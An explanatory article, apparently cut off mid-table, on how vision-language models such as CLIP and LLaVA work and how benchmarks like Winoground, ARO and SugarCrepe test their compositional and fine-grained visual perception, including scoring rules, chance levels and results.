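# Benchmarks of fine-grained visual perception in vision-language models, and why models fail on cases people find easy

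## How a vision-language model gets from an image to an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text together. People use such models to search photo collections by typing a phrase, to caption pictures, and to ask a chatbot about a photograph or a chart. Since 2022 researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) on which these models fail at things almost anyone can do. *Winoground* (2022), by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, tests whether a model can match two images with two captions made of the same words. In one pair, the first caption is "the tree is in the shopping cart", and the second swaps the tree and the cart. Given a photo of a small tree standing in a shopping cart, a person picks the right caption at a glance, but a model that can name both the tree and the cart may still pick the wrong one.

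How a model could get this wrong depends on how it gets from the pixels to the answer, and there are two main designs. A CLIP-type model separately converts the image and the text into lists of numbers, then outputs a score for how well they match. A multimodal language model is a language model, like those behind chatbots, that also takes in an image and answers in words.

### Scoring a match: CLIP-type models

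The first design is named after CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks, a vision encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that represents the image or text.

The vision encoder first cuts the image into small squares, or patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, the Vision Transformer, and the most widely used versions of CLIP follow it. An image of $H \times W$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a 224 × 224 image with 14-pixel patches gives 256. Each of these patches holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position,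 and passes the sequence through a transformer, the kind of network that language models also use. In each layer, every patch's vector takes in information from all the others. An extra vector, which belongs to no patch, goes through the same layers, and its final state becomes the embedding of the whole image.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the encoder has to learn every spatial relation between patches, such as left and right or above and below, from its data. Small objects are a separate problem. If software shrinks a photo from 1,344 pixels wide to 224, a road sign 60 pixels wide shrinks to 10, which is narrower than one patch. Smaller patches help, but halving a patch's side quadruples the number of patches and so increases the computation required.

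The text encoder turns the caption into a vector of the same length. The model's score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. To choose between two captions, one computes the score for each and takes the higher. A CLIP-type model gives nothing else: no sentence, and no explanation of the choice.

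The scores mean something only because of how OpenAI trained the encoders. The method, contrastive training, works on one batch of image-caption pairs at a time. Suppose a batch has three pairs. The encoders produce three image embeddings and three text embeddings, which makes nine possible scores (these numbers are invented):

| | "a dog on a sofa" | "a horse eating grass" | "a tree in a shopping cart" |
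|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| photo of the horse | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| photo of the tree | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Training raises the three scores on the diagonal, where image and caption belong together, and lowers the other six. In more detail, it turns the scores $c_{ij}$ in each row into probabilities,

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s\,c_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s\,c_{ik})},$$

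where $s$ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. With $s = 10$, the photo of the tree gets its own caption with probability 0.74. The loss, which is the number that training drives down, combines the average of $-\log p_{ii}$ over the three rows with the same average over the three columns, where each caption has to find its image. OpenAI trained CLIP this way on 400 million pairs from the internet.

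If the text encoder ignored word order and gave "a shopping cart in a tree" exactly the same vector as "a tree in a shopping cart", no number in the table would change, and neither would the loss. The words "tree" and "cart" are enough to separate the third photo from a dog and a horse. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) hypothesize more generally that contrastive training puts little pressure on a model to learn word order, because the model can do well at finding the matching caption among many without it. The pressure is probably not zero, since a real batch holds far more than three pairs and some of its captions will describe similar scenes. But a caption with the same words and the opposite meaning will hardly ever turn up by chance.

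Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose deliberately adding such captions, called hard negatives, to the training batch. A hard negative is a wrong caption or image that differs from the right one in a single respect. Adding "a shopping cart in a tree" to the batch as a fourth caption makes the loss depend on word order. Benchmarks also use hard negatives as the wrong options in their questions.

The two encoders exchange no information before the final score. This is useful for image search, because a company can embed all its photos in advance and compare them with any later query. The drawback, which *NeoMME* (2026) also describes, is limited interaction between image and text. The vision encoder produces one vector for the image before any question arrives, and a caption cannot restore details missing from that vector.

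### Writing an answer: multimodal language models

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides modern models into three parts: a vision encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the image's vectors. LLaVA, a simple example described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), combines CLIP's vision encoder with an existing language model, Vicuna.

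Suppose someone gives LLaVA the photo and asks whether the tree is in the cart. The vision encoder processes the photo as before, but LLaVA takes the separate patch vectors from around the encoder's last layer, where CLIP would use the single summary vector. These patch vectors don't have the format that the language model needs. A connector, which in LLaVA is one learned matrix $W$, converts them: $H = WZ$, where $Z$ holds the patch vectors and $H$ the result. The vectors in $H$ have the same length as the ones that stand for words inside the language model, so the image can go into the same sequence as the question. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with probability

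$$p(\text{answer}\mid H,\text{question})=\prod_i p(x_i\mid H,\text{question},x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Each new token depends on the image vectors, the question, and the previous tokens, but only the image vectors come from the photo. The language model learned from a great deal of text before it received any image, and the question alone often makes some answers likelier than others. For example, "a shopping cart" is an unlikely answer to a question about what is in a tree. The tendency to give the answer that is common in text or training data, regardless of what the image shows, is called a language prior.

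Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the vision encoder and the language model and fitted only $W$, on about 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the language model as well, on 158,000 example exchanges about images, which a text-only GPT-4 had written from captions and lists of object positions, without the images. Because the vision encoder stayed frozen in both stages, LLaVA's training could not teach it to represent details that CLIP's training had let it discard. Other developers update the encoder or train one from scratch.

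Connectors differ in how much they pass on. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) distinguishes projections, which keep one vector for every patch, as LLaVA's matrix does, from resamplers, which compress the image into a fixed number of vectors. The resampler in DeepMind's Flamingo outputs 64 vectors, and the one in BLIP-2 outputs 32, or one for every eight patches of a 256-patch image. Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of connector matters, though one would expect compression to lose detail. The Honeybee paper credits large gains to a connector that preserves local structure, while the MM1 paper reports that the choice of connector was almost negligible compared with image resolution and the number of image vectors.

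Most multimodal language models still use the same design, in which a connector joins a pre-trained encoder to a separately pre-trained language model, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The paper counts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among multimodal language models. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a vision encoder with 27 layers and about 0.4 billion parameters, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026). Its patches are 14 pixels wide, the same as in the CLIP encoder that LLaVA used. The design assumes that the vision encoder already delivers image content at a high enough level for the language model to work with, according to *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026).

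A few recent models have no separate vision encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts the image into 48-pixel patches and uses a single learned matrix to convert each one into an input for the language model. Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines Lab, does much the same with 40-pixel patches and a small four-layer network. Harwath and colleagues tested whether part of Gemma-4 12B still acts as an encoder. They gave the model 797 photos, each with no caption, with its own caption, and with captions from other photos, and compared the resulting image vectors layer by layer. The caption made almost no difference through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, but after that the vectors diverged quickly. They conclude that the early layers have become an implicit encoder. The change was less distinct in the smaller version of Inkling, where the image vectors became slightly sensitive to the text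 at about layer 10 and stayed only slightly sensitive almost to the end.

The first benchmarks tested models that only score how well an image and a text match. Thrush and colleagues tested CLIP, its relatives and several older models that process image and text in a single network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP, BLIP, FLAVA and X-VLM. Most people now use multimodal language models, and the later benchmarks mostly test those.

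A failure of CLIP in 2022 therefore does not automatically carry over to a multimodal language model. Such a model often uses CLIP's vision encoder, so it misses whatever that encoder misses. But it does not use CLIP's text encoder, so the caption never has to fit into one vector, and the argument about word order is much weaker. Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly speculated that the image generator Imagen did better on tests of compositionality because it processed its prompts with a language model, while other generators relied on CLIP's text encoder.

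### What the benchmarks test, and against what

Fine-grained perception means registering details of an image beyond its general subject, such as which way a dog faces, how many chairs there are, or whether two shapes touch. Many computer-vision researchers instead use "fine-grained" to mean telling apart closely related categories, such as bird species or car models. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this second ability with 1.01 million questions. Unlike saying which way a dog faces, naming a bird's species also requires knowledge of birds.

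Compositionality means that a description's meaning depends on how its words combine as well as which words it contains. The captions about the tree and the cart differ only in how their words combine.

A score on any of these benchmarks means little without the chance level, the score that random answers would get. The chance level depends on the scoring rule. Some of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests offer two captions to choose from (chance is 50%), and others offer five (20%). The benchmark in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) asks a question about each of two similar images and gives credit only when both answers are right, so guessing between two options each time succeeds 25% of the time.

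The human baseline, the score of people on the same questions, depends on who they were and how the researchers asked. Thrush and colleagues showed crowd workers one image with one caption at a time and asked whether the two matched. They scored each combination by the share of workers who said yes, out of at least ten. They call this a more conservative baseline than the perfect score of the experts who wrote the questions.

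Researchers can also test what information a model's internal vectors hold, without relying on its answers, by applying a simple readout called a probe. If a probe can separate left-facing dogs from right-facing ones using only the vision encoder's output, then that output contains the direction, whatever the full model answers. Similarly, Yu and colleagues use a model's image vectors directly to classify and retrieve pictures, without a language model. Chain of thought, by contrast, is intermediate reasoning that the model writes as part of its output before it answers.

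### Two readings of a wrong answer

If a multimodal language model mistakenly places a cart in a tree, it may not have registered the cart's position. *Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes many errors to this kind of failure. It argues that if CLIP gives two visibly different photos nearly the same embedding, CLIP has encoded at least one of them ambiguously, and the language model that uses its output inherits the ambiguity. This does not necessarily follow for a model like LLaVA, which receives CLIP's patch vectors, because these may differ even when the single embeddings are nearly the same.

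The other possibility is that the model registered the detail but did not use it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) starts from cases in which models fail at fine visual detail although their internal vectors still contain the information. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, give an example that can be observed without probing the model's internal vectors. Asked "What color is the car?" about a photo with several cars of different colors, the model lists every car and its color correctly, then commits to a single color anyway. Dai and colleagues define a perceptual failure as one in which the evidence the model extracts from the image lacks what the decision requires, and a process failure as one in which the evidence contains what is required but the answer does not follow from it.

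The boundary between perception and reasoning is partly a matter of definition. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies an error as perceptual if it concerns a property explicitly present in the image, such as scale, geometry or facing direction, and as a reasoning error only if the model fails to combine correct facts into a valid conclusion. The car example would presumably count as a reasoning error, although it requires no difficult deduction.

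*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) splits the second possibility in two. A model can read every side length off a diagram correctly and then add them up wrongly, which is a failure of reasoning. Or it can register the evidence, be capable of the reasoning, and still answer from a language prior. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better encoder or a higher resolution may fix a failure to register the evidence, and longer reasoning may fix bad arithmetic, but neither obviously stops a model from answering from a language prior.

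The final answer does not show which of these happened, and even a right answer may be a lucky guess. Ding and colleagues therefore ask the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question, which tests whether it located the evidence. They also replace the image with an accurate written description and ask the original question again, which tests the reasoning alone. If the boxes and the answer from the description are right but the answer from the image is wrong, they attribute the error to the model failing to use evidence it had found.

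## Winoground: two images and two captions made of the same words

Winoground, the source of the tree and shopping cart example, has 400 sets of two images and two captions. The two captions in each set contain the same words in a different order, so a model that registers only which words occur cannot tell them apart. Thrush and colleagues took the format from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language test with pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what "they" or "it" refers to.

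Four annotators with experience in vision-and-language research and computational linguistics made all the sets by hand. They chose images from the Getty Images stock library, under a licence that lets the researchers distribute the images for research, and wrote the captions. A set was included only if its annotator preferred the two correct pairings of image and caption to the two incorrect ones. The captions in a set may share morphemes (meaningful parts of words) instead of whole words, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Winoground has only 800 images and 800 captions, while ARO, the benchmark of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, has more than 50,000 test cases.

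The annotators also labelled each set by what changes between its captions. In 141 sets the captions swap objects, as in "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". In 233 sets they swap words that express a relation or property, such as verbs, adjectives or prepositions ("a person stands and a dog sits"). In the other 26 they do both, or turn one part of speech into another, as in "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire".

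Some sets also have a label for their images. In 41 sets the model has to understand a symbolic depiction, such as a child's drawing. In 24 pragmatic sets, a caption has to be read non-literally, or has two possible readings, one more natural than the other. In 31 sets both images come from the same photo series, so they usually show the same people against a similar background.

### The three scores

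A model under test gives every pair of image and caption a match score $s$. Let caption $C_0$ belong to image $I_0$, and $C_1$ to $I_1$. A set passes the text test if the model picks the right caption for each image:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1).$$

It passes the image test if the model picks the right image for each caption:

$$s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_0,I_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_0).$$

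A model passes the group test on a set if it passes both the text and image tests. The text, image and group scores are the percentages of the 400 sets on which the model passes each test.

Here is one set with invented match scores:

| | photo of a tree in a cart | photo of a cart in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| "the tree is in the shopping cart" | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| "the shopping cart is in the tree" | 0.28 | 0.34 |

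The correct caption scores higher for both photos, 0.31 to 0.28 for the first and 0.34 to 0.33 for the second, so the set passes the text test. But "the tree is in the shopping cart" scores higher with the second photo (0.33) than with the photo it describes (0.31), so the set fails the image test and therefore the group test.

If the four scores are random, each of the two comparisons in the text test comes out right half the time. The comparisons share no scores, so the chance level is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same is true of the image test. The group test requires passing both, but they use the same four scores, so their chance levels can't be multiplied. Passing both means that each right pairing scores higher than each wrong pairing. Four different scores have 4! = 24 possible orderings, and the right pairings take the top two places in 2 × 2 = 4 of them, so the chance level is 4/24 = 1/6,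 or 16.7%. Papers sometimes get this wrong. For example, *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) gives 6.3%, which is 1/4 × 1/4.

### Results in 2022

Thrush and colleagues tested 19 versions of 12 models. Crowd workers, the human baseline, scored 89.5 for text, 88.5 for image and 85.5 for group. The best model scores were 38.0 for text (UNITER), 20.5 for image (FLAVA) and 14.5 for group (VinVL). CLIP scored 30.75, 10.5 and 8.0. Six of the 12 models beat chance on the text score, but none did on the image or group score.

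A model can do worse than random numbers. Suppose its match score were just the sum of one number for how ordinary the image looks and another for how natural the caption sounds, regardless of how well the two fit. The model would pick the same image for both captions and the same caption for both images, so it would fail all three tests on every set. Random scores would pass the group test on a sixth of the sets. A score well below chance therefore suggests that the match scores depend mostly on the image alone or the caption alone. In the invented example, the second photo has a higher score than the first with either caption.

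The same-series images fit this explanation. On these sets, 12 of the 19 model versions had a group score of 0%, while people scored 91.3%. CLIP had a text score of 8.7% and an image score of 0%. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the vision encoders may be too weak to tell such similar images apart, so the models fall back on a general preference for one image or caption. The sample is small, though. The percentages are all multiples of 1/23, so they apparently cover 23 sets rather than the 31 with this label. Even so, a model scoring at random would fail the group test on all 23 sets only about 1.5% of the time.

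The gap between models and people was also wider on longer captions. From captions with one main predicate to captions with two, such as "left is blue and right is red", people's group score rose from 82.5 to 93.5, while VinVL's fell from 17.5 to 6.5. CLIP did as well as people only on the text score for the 26 sets that swap both objects and relations, where it scored 80.8 and people scored 76.9. Many of these captions are short and involve little composition, like the one about the watch and the present.

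### The human baseline

Thrush and colleagues recruited the crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers had to speak English, have a good record on the platform and pass a ten-question test. They saw one image with one caption at a time and judged whether the two matched. The share of yes answers served as the match score for that pair, and the rest of the calculation was the same as for a model.

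This procedure explains why people did badly on the pragmatic sets, where they scored 58.8 for text and 41.2 for both image and group. In one set, a child looks at someone through a magnifying glass in one image and holds the glass at their side in the other. The captions are "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass" and "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them". The workers preferred the correct image for the first caption. But all ten reasonably accepted the second caption for both images, since the child has a magnifying glass in both, and the resulting tie counted as a failure.

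The figure of 85.5 probably underestimates what people can do. Thrush and colleagues suspect that the human scores would be substantially higher if the workers had seen both images and both captions together, or if many more workers had judged each pair. The figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8 to 97.2 calculated by splitting the sets into four groups of 100.

### Sets that test something else

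Winoground's sets differ in more than word order. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, went through all 400 and found that many require other abilities as well, or don't require compositional understanding at all. They defined six categories, which overlap:

| Category | Sets | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compositional | 30 | the swapped words belong to an idiom or a compound | "fishing for compliments" |
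| Ambiguously correct | 46 | a caption fits both images, or neither quite, so only a comparison settles the matter | |
| Visually difficult | 38 | the deciding detail is small, blurred or in the background | a person's eye color |
| Unusual image | 56 | the scene is unrealistic or very rare | |
| Unusual text | 50 | the caption is awkward, ungrammatical or misspelled | "the water rests below the sail" |
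| Complex reasoning | 78 | the answer requires world knowledge or several steps | a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear is not |

Non-compositional sets should be easier than the rest of the benchmark, and sets in the other categories should be harder. Diwan and colleagues tested CLIP, UNITER and LXMERT on each category. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on the non-compositional sets. Its image and group scores were 0 on the 38 visually difficult sets. For some of these, the low-resolution image that CLIP receives may lack the necessary detail.

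The objection is reasonable, because if a model doesn't know which animals are cold-blooded, its wrong answer is weak evidence about its perception or its handling of word order. But 171 sets fall into none of the six categories, and all three models did badly on those too. The extra difficulties therefore can't account for the whole failure, although they make the overall score hard to interpret. Diwan and colleagues recommend reporting the categories separately.

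They also criticized the human baseline because it relied on yes-or-no questions. When two captions both fit an image, people had no way to mark one as the better fit, so someone who judged every pair correctly could still score zero on an ambiguous set.

Diwan and colleagues also tested whether the models fail because the two captions look so alike. They used software to paraphrase every caption, for example turning "a human viewing a cat on a screen" into "a person who looks at a cat on a screen", and combined the match scores of the paraphrases with that of the original. If the shared wording had been the main problem, this should have helped, but CLIP's group score rose only from 9.5 to 9.75 and UNITER's from 7.25 to 8.25.

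Before running this test, Diwan and colleagues trained simple linear probes to separate the paraphrases of one caption from the paraphrases of the other. The probes on UNITER and LXMERT separated them perfectly in more than 80% of cases. From this, they conclude that these models represent the difference between the captions, and that the problem is more likely in connecting it to the image.

The case is weaker for CLIP. Linear probes succeeded only 3.5% of the time, and more flexible probes beat chance by about 10 percentage points. The paraphrases also varied in quality. One replaced "cat" with "device", and including the match scores of bad paraphrases in the average might cancel the benefit of good ones.

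### Scoring a model that writes answers

Winoground requires a number for each of the four pairs, which a CLIP-type model supplies directly. A multimodal language model writes text instead. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, turn the caption into a question and use the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

$$s(C,I)=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid I,\ \text{"Does this figure show '}C\text{'? Please answer yes or no."})$$

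They call this VQAScore. The model doesn't need any further training, and the three tests work as before.

Scoring each pairing by the model's answer alone, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, is simpler but creates ties. If the model says yes to both captions for the same photo, the set fails, even if the model was almost certain about the right caption and only slightly favored yes for the wrong one. A set passes only if the model says yes to both right pairings and no to both wrong ones, so the text, image and group scores are always equal. A model that answers at random passes 1 set in 16.

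In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared scores based on a model's probabilities with scores based on its plain answers. They broke each caption into several yes-or-no questions and used the same questions and the same model for both: Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The group score was 64.8 with probabilities and 48.5 with plain answers.

A model's Winoground score depends partly on whether its developer reveals the probabilities it assigns to words. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) used the older GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide these probabilities in September 2025, when the tests were run.

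### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Models' group scores have risen from below chance to within about nine points of the crowd workers' score. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) reported 30.5 with a method that breaks captions into questions. The best earlier result that Zhu and colleagues list is 58.75, from GPT-4V with elaborate prompting. The table shows model scores since 2022, all on the group test defined above.

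| Model | Text | Image | Group | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 30.75 | 10.5 | 8.0 | Thrush and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 51.5 | 50.5 | 36.5 | Bhattacharya |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2025) | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 | Bhattacharya |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | | | 69.75 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 83.2 | 82.8 | 75.5 | Ramos and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-27B (2026) | | | 76.7 | Ramos and colleagues |
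| Crowd workers | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | Thrush and colleagues |

CLIP's image score was a third of its text score, but Qwen3.5-27B's two scores are nearly equal. At least in this model, the earlier tendency to favor one image regardless of the caption has largely disappeared.

Newer models also seem to use word order. Bhattacharya swapped the subject and object in each caption and scored the models again, still counting the original pairings as correct. CLIP's group score, which was already low, fell only from 9.0 to 7.5, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's fell from 62.8 to 43.0. Even a model with perfect command of word order could keep some of its score, because the swap doesn't reverse the meaning of captions in the many sets that differ in an adjective or a preposition.

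Progress is uneven across current models. Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore on eleven open-weight models. Gemma-4-31B scored 72.8, but InternVL3.5-14B scored 40.7, well below the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B at 66.2. Qwen3.8-27B scored 13.5 points lower than the older Qwen3.6-27B. Gemma-4-12B, the model without a separate vision encoder, scored lowest at 19.8, barely above chance. But *BEiTScore* (2026) reports that even small models that only score how well an image and caption match can now beat chance, which many earlier ones could not.

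Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score itself underestimates models. Their alternative compares the two possible ways of matching the whole set, and a set passes if

$$s(C_0,I_0)+s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)+s(C_1,I_0).$$

The invented example passes this test because 0.31 + 0.34 = 0.65 is greater than 0.33 + 0.28 = 0.61. If a model gives one image higher scores whatever the caption, the excess is added to both sums and cancels. Under this rule GPT-4.1's score rises from 69.75 to 91.38, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result above human performance.

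However, the comparison with people is unfair. The crowd workers scored 85.5 under the stricter rule, which random scores pass a sixth of the time, compared with half the time for the new rule. The new rule also uses the fact that each caption belongs to a different image, which the workers could not do because they saw one image-caption pair at a time. The rule is more informative about CLIP. One version of CLIP rises from 7.25 to 60, ten points above the new chance level, so its match scores contain a little information about which caption goes with which image that is not visible in the ordinary group score.

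Newer models may have been trained on the test. Thrush and colleagues put Winoground on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face in 2022 with the correct pairings, and developers collecting training data from the web could have included it. Models may also have trained on the Getty photos with Getty's own descriptions, which would probably help less because those are not the benchmark's captions. It is unclear whether any of the 2025 and 2026 models trained on the sets. Differences between models don't settle the question, because Qwen3.5-4B could beat InternVL3.5-14B either by perceiving images better or by having trained on the answers. New sets with unpublished photos would be a cleaner test.

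## ARO and SugarCrepe: wrong captions, and how text-only models picked the right one

Four annotators wrote Winoground's 400 sets by hand, too few to measure reliably how a model handles any one relation, such as "behind" or "wearing". For ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a program to produce far more questions by rewriting the captions and labels that image collections already have. But the rewritten captions often sound absurd or ungrammatical, and *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can often pick the right caption without the image.

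### ARO's four tests

The relation and attribute tests use Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photos with labels for the objects, their properties and the relations between them. A program finds two labelled objects that each span at least a quarter of the photo's width and height, and crops the photo to the smallest rectangle that contains both. It then fills in a template to make the right caption ("the horse is eating the grass") and swaps the objects to make the wrong one ("the grass is eating the horse"). The relation test leaves out symmetric relations such as "near", for which both captions would be true, and has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations.

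The attribute test, which has 28,748 cases, swaps the properties of two objects instead. For a photo with a crouched cat and an open door, the wrong caption is "the open cat and the crouched door".

The two word-order tests use COCO and Flickr30k, collections of everyday photos with captions that people wrote. The program shuffles each caption in four ways, and the model has to pick the original out of the five versions. Here is what happens to "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair":

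| What the program shuffles | Result |
|---|---|
| Nouns and adjectives | "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene" |
| Everything except nouns and adjectives | "remarkable scene behind a blue ball with a green chair" |
| Groups of three words | "a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind" |
| Words within each group of three | "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair" |

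Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested four models (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Relations | Attributes | COCO order | Flickr30k order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46 | 59 |
| BLIP | 59 | 88 | 32 | 37 |
| X-VLM | 73 | 87 | 36 | 47 |
| FLAVA | 24 | 73 | 4 | 13 |

BLIP and X-VLM did well on attributes, but no model did well on everything. BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. FLAVA scored far below chance on relations and word order, so it systematically preferred the wrong captions rather than ignoring word order.

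The relation score weights all 48 relations equally, which hides the results on the two largest. "To the left of" and "to the right of" have 7,741 cases each, almost two thirds of the test, and every model scored between 49% and 52% on them. The equal counts suggest that each pair of objects appears once each way, for example as "the dog is to the left of the cat" and "the cat is to the right of the dog". A model that prefers captions starting with the cat would then get one case wrong and the other right. A model has to use the image to score above 50% on these two relations, and apparently none did.

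Most other relations lack this balance. For "wearing", a model that prefers captions with the person first will nearly always choose the right answer.

### Why a bag of words is enough

CLIP and its relatives had looked strong before ARO because researchers mostly tested them on retrieval: given a photo, find its caption among the captions of thousands of photos, or the reverse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated this test after damaging the data. In one version they shuffled all the words in every caption. In another they cut every photo into nine tiles and shuffled the tiles. The table shows how often the model ranked a right caption first on COCO's 5,000 test photos:

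| | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 81% |
| All words shuffled | 34% | 69% |
| Nine image tiles shuffled | 28% | 59% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal, which understates them. CLIP lost about a third of its score when the words were shuffled and more when the image tiles were. But a random guess would succeed about once in 5,000 tries, so most of the information the models need for retrieval survives the shuffling. For example, "eating the grass horse the" still singles out the few photos that contain both a horse and grass.

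Contrastive training is retrieval on a smaller scale, so the result is relevant to the hypothesis that a model can reach a low training loss without learning word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this a shortcut, in which the model learns to treat a caption as an unordered collection of words, or "bag of words", because that is nearly sufficient for the training task.

The retrieval experiment supports this only indirectly, because it tested models that were already trained. Some of the drop in performance may have come from giving the encoder scrambled text it wasn't trained on, rather than from losing useful information about word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite a more direct test, in which other researchers trained contrastive models on bags of words instead of captions and found no significant harm to image classification.

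Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, accept the explanation and add that caption length matters. A long caption names so many things that its words alone identify the photo. For a short phrase like "a red couch", the words alone are probably not enough, because many photos contain a couch and something else that is red, so the model has to connect the color to the couch.

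Pham and colleagues also blame the architecture, because each encoder outputs a single vector that mixes objects and attributes from different parts of the caption or image. They cite a case where CLIP matched a photo of an eggplant and a lemon to the caption "a purple lemon". If the connection between color and object is already lost when the encoder produces its vector, changing the loss on that vector will do little to restore it. They therefore train the model to match each image to the individual noun phrases in its caption, and let each phrase draw on the patch vectors before the encoder combines them. They report state-of-the-art results on SugarCrepe with only a modest drop in ordinary image classification.

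### NegCLIP: adding the wrong captions to training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, which they call NegCLIP. They took a trained CLIP model and continued its training on COCO with hard negatives in every batch:

1. Software swaps two words or phrases of the same kind in each caption. A caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water becomes one about a zebra eating grass and a horse drinking water.
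2. For each photo, the three most similar photos in the dataset are candidates for a second kind of hard negative. Training adds one of them to the batch at random, along with its own caption and a swapped version of that caption.
3. A batch of $N$ images now has $2N$ captions, and every image has to find its own caption among all of them. The swapped captions don't have to find an image, because no image matches them.

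In the invented batch of three photos from the first section, the photo of the tree got its own caption with probability 0.74. Suppose we add a swapped version of each caption. If the text encoder ignores word order, each swapped caption gets the same score as its original, so the sum in the denominator doubles and the probability falls to 0.37. The photo's loss, $-\log p$, rises from 0.31 to 1.00. To bring it back down, the model has to score "a shopping cart in a tree" lower than "a tree in a shopping cart", which it can't do unless word order changes the embedding.

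Fine-tuning on COCO could itself change the scores, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without the hard negatives (accuracy in percent):

| | CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| COCO order | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Flickr30k order | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| ImageNet (image classification) | 75 | 74 | 72 |

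Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse at word order, while hard negatives almost doubled its score on COCO. The price was three points on ImageNet.

NegCLIP's gain on relations is less impressive than it looks. It scored exactly 50% on left and right. If every case counts equally, instead of every relation, it gets at most about 63% of the relation test right, even assuming it made no mistakes on verbs. Its accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%, though ordinary fine-tuning also lowered it, to 34%.

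NegCLIP was also trained on the kind of edit that ARO tests, but this did not improve its group score on Winoground. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (Herzig, Mendelson and colleagues, 2023) lists a score of 8.0 for both CLIP and NegCLIP.

### Models that never saw the image

Hsieh and colleagues suspected that the wrong captions could be identified from the text alone. They gave the captions to two text-only baselines. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Each picked the caption it scored higher.

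They compared these two with 17 versions of CLIP on ten tasks. Four came from ARO and the rest from CREPE and VL-CheckList, two benchmarks that also generate wrong captions by rule. The table gives the best CLIP version and the better text-only baseline on each task:

| Task | Best CLIP version | Better text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ARO relations | 53.9 | 61.7 |
| ARO attributes | 63.4 | 82.6 |
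| ARO COCO order | 44.9 | 74.3 |
| ARO Flickr30k order | 52.5 | 76.3 |
| CREPE replaced words | 27.6 | 43.7 |
| CREPE swapped words | 32.7 | 70.8 |
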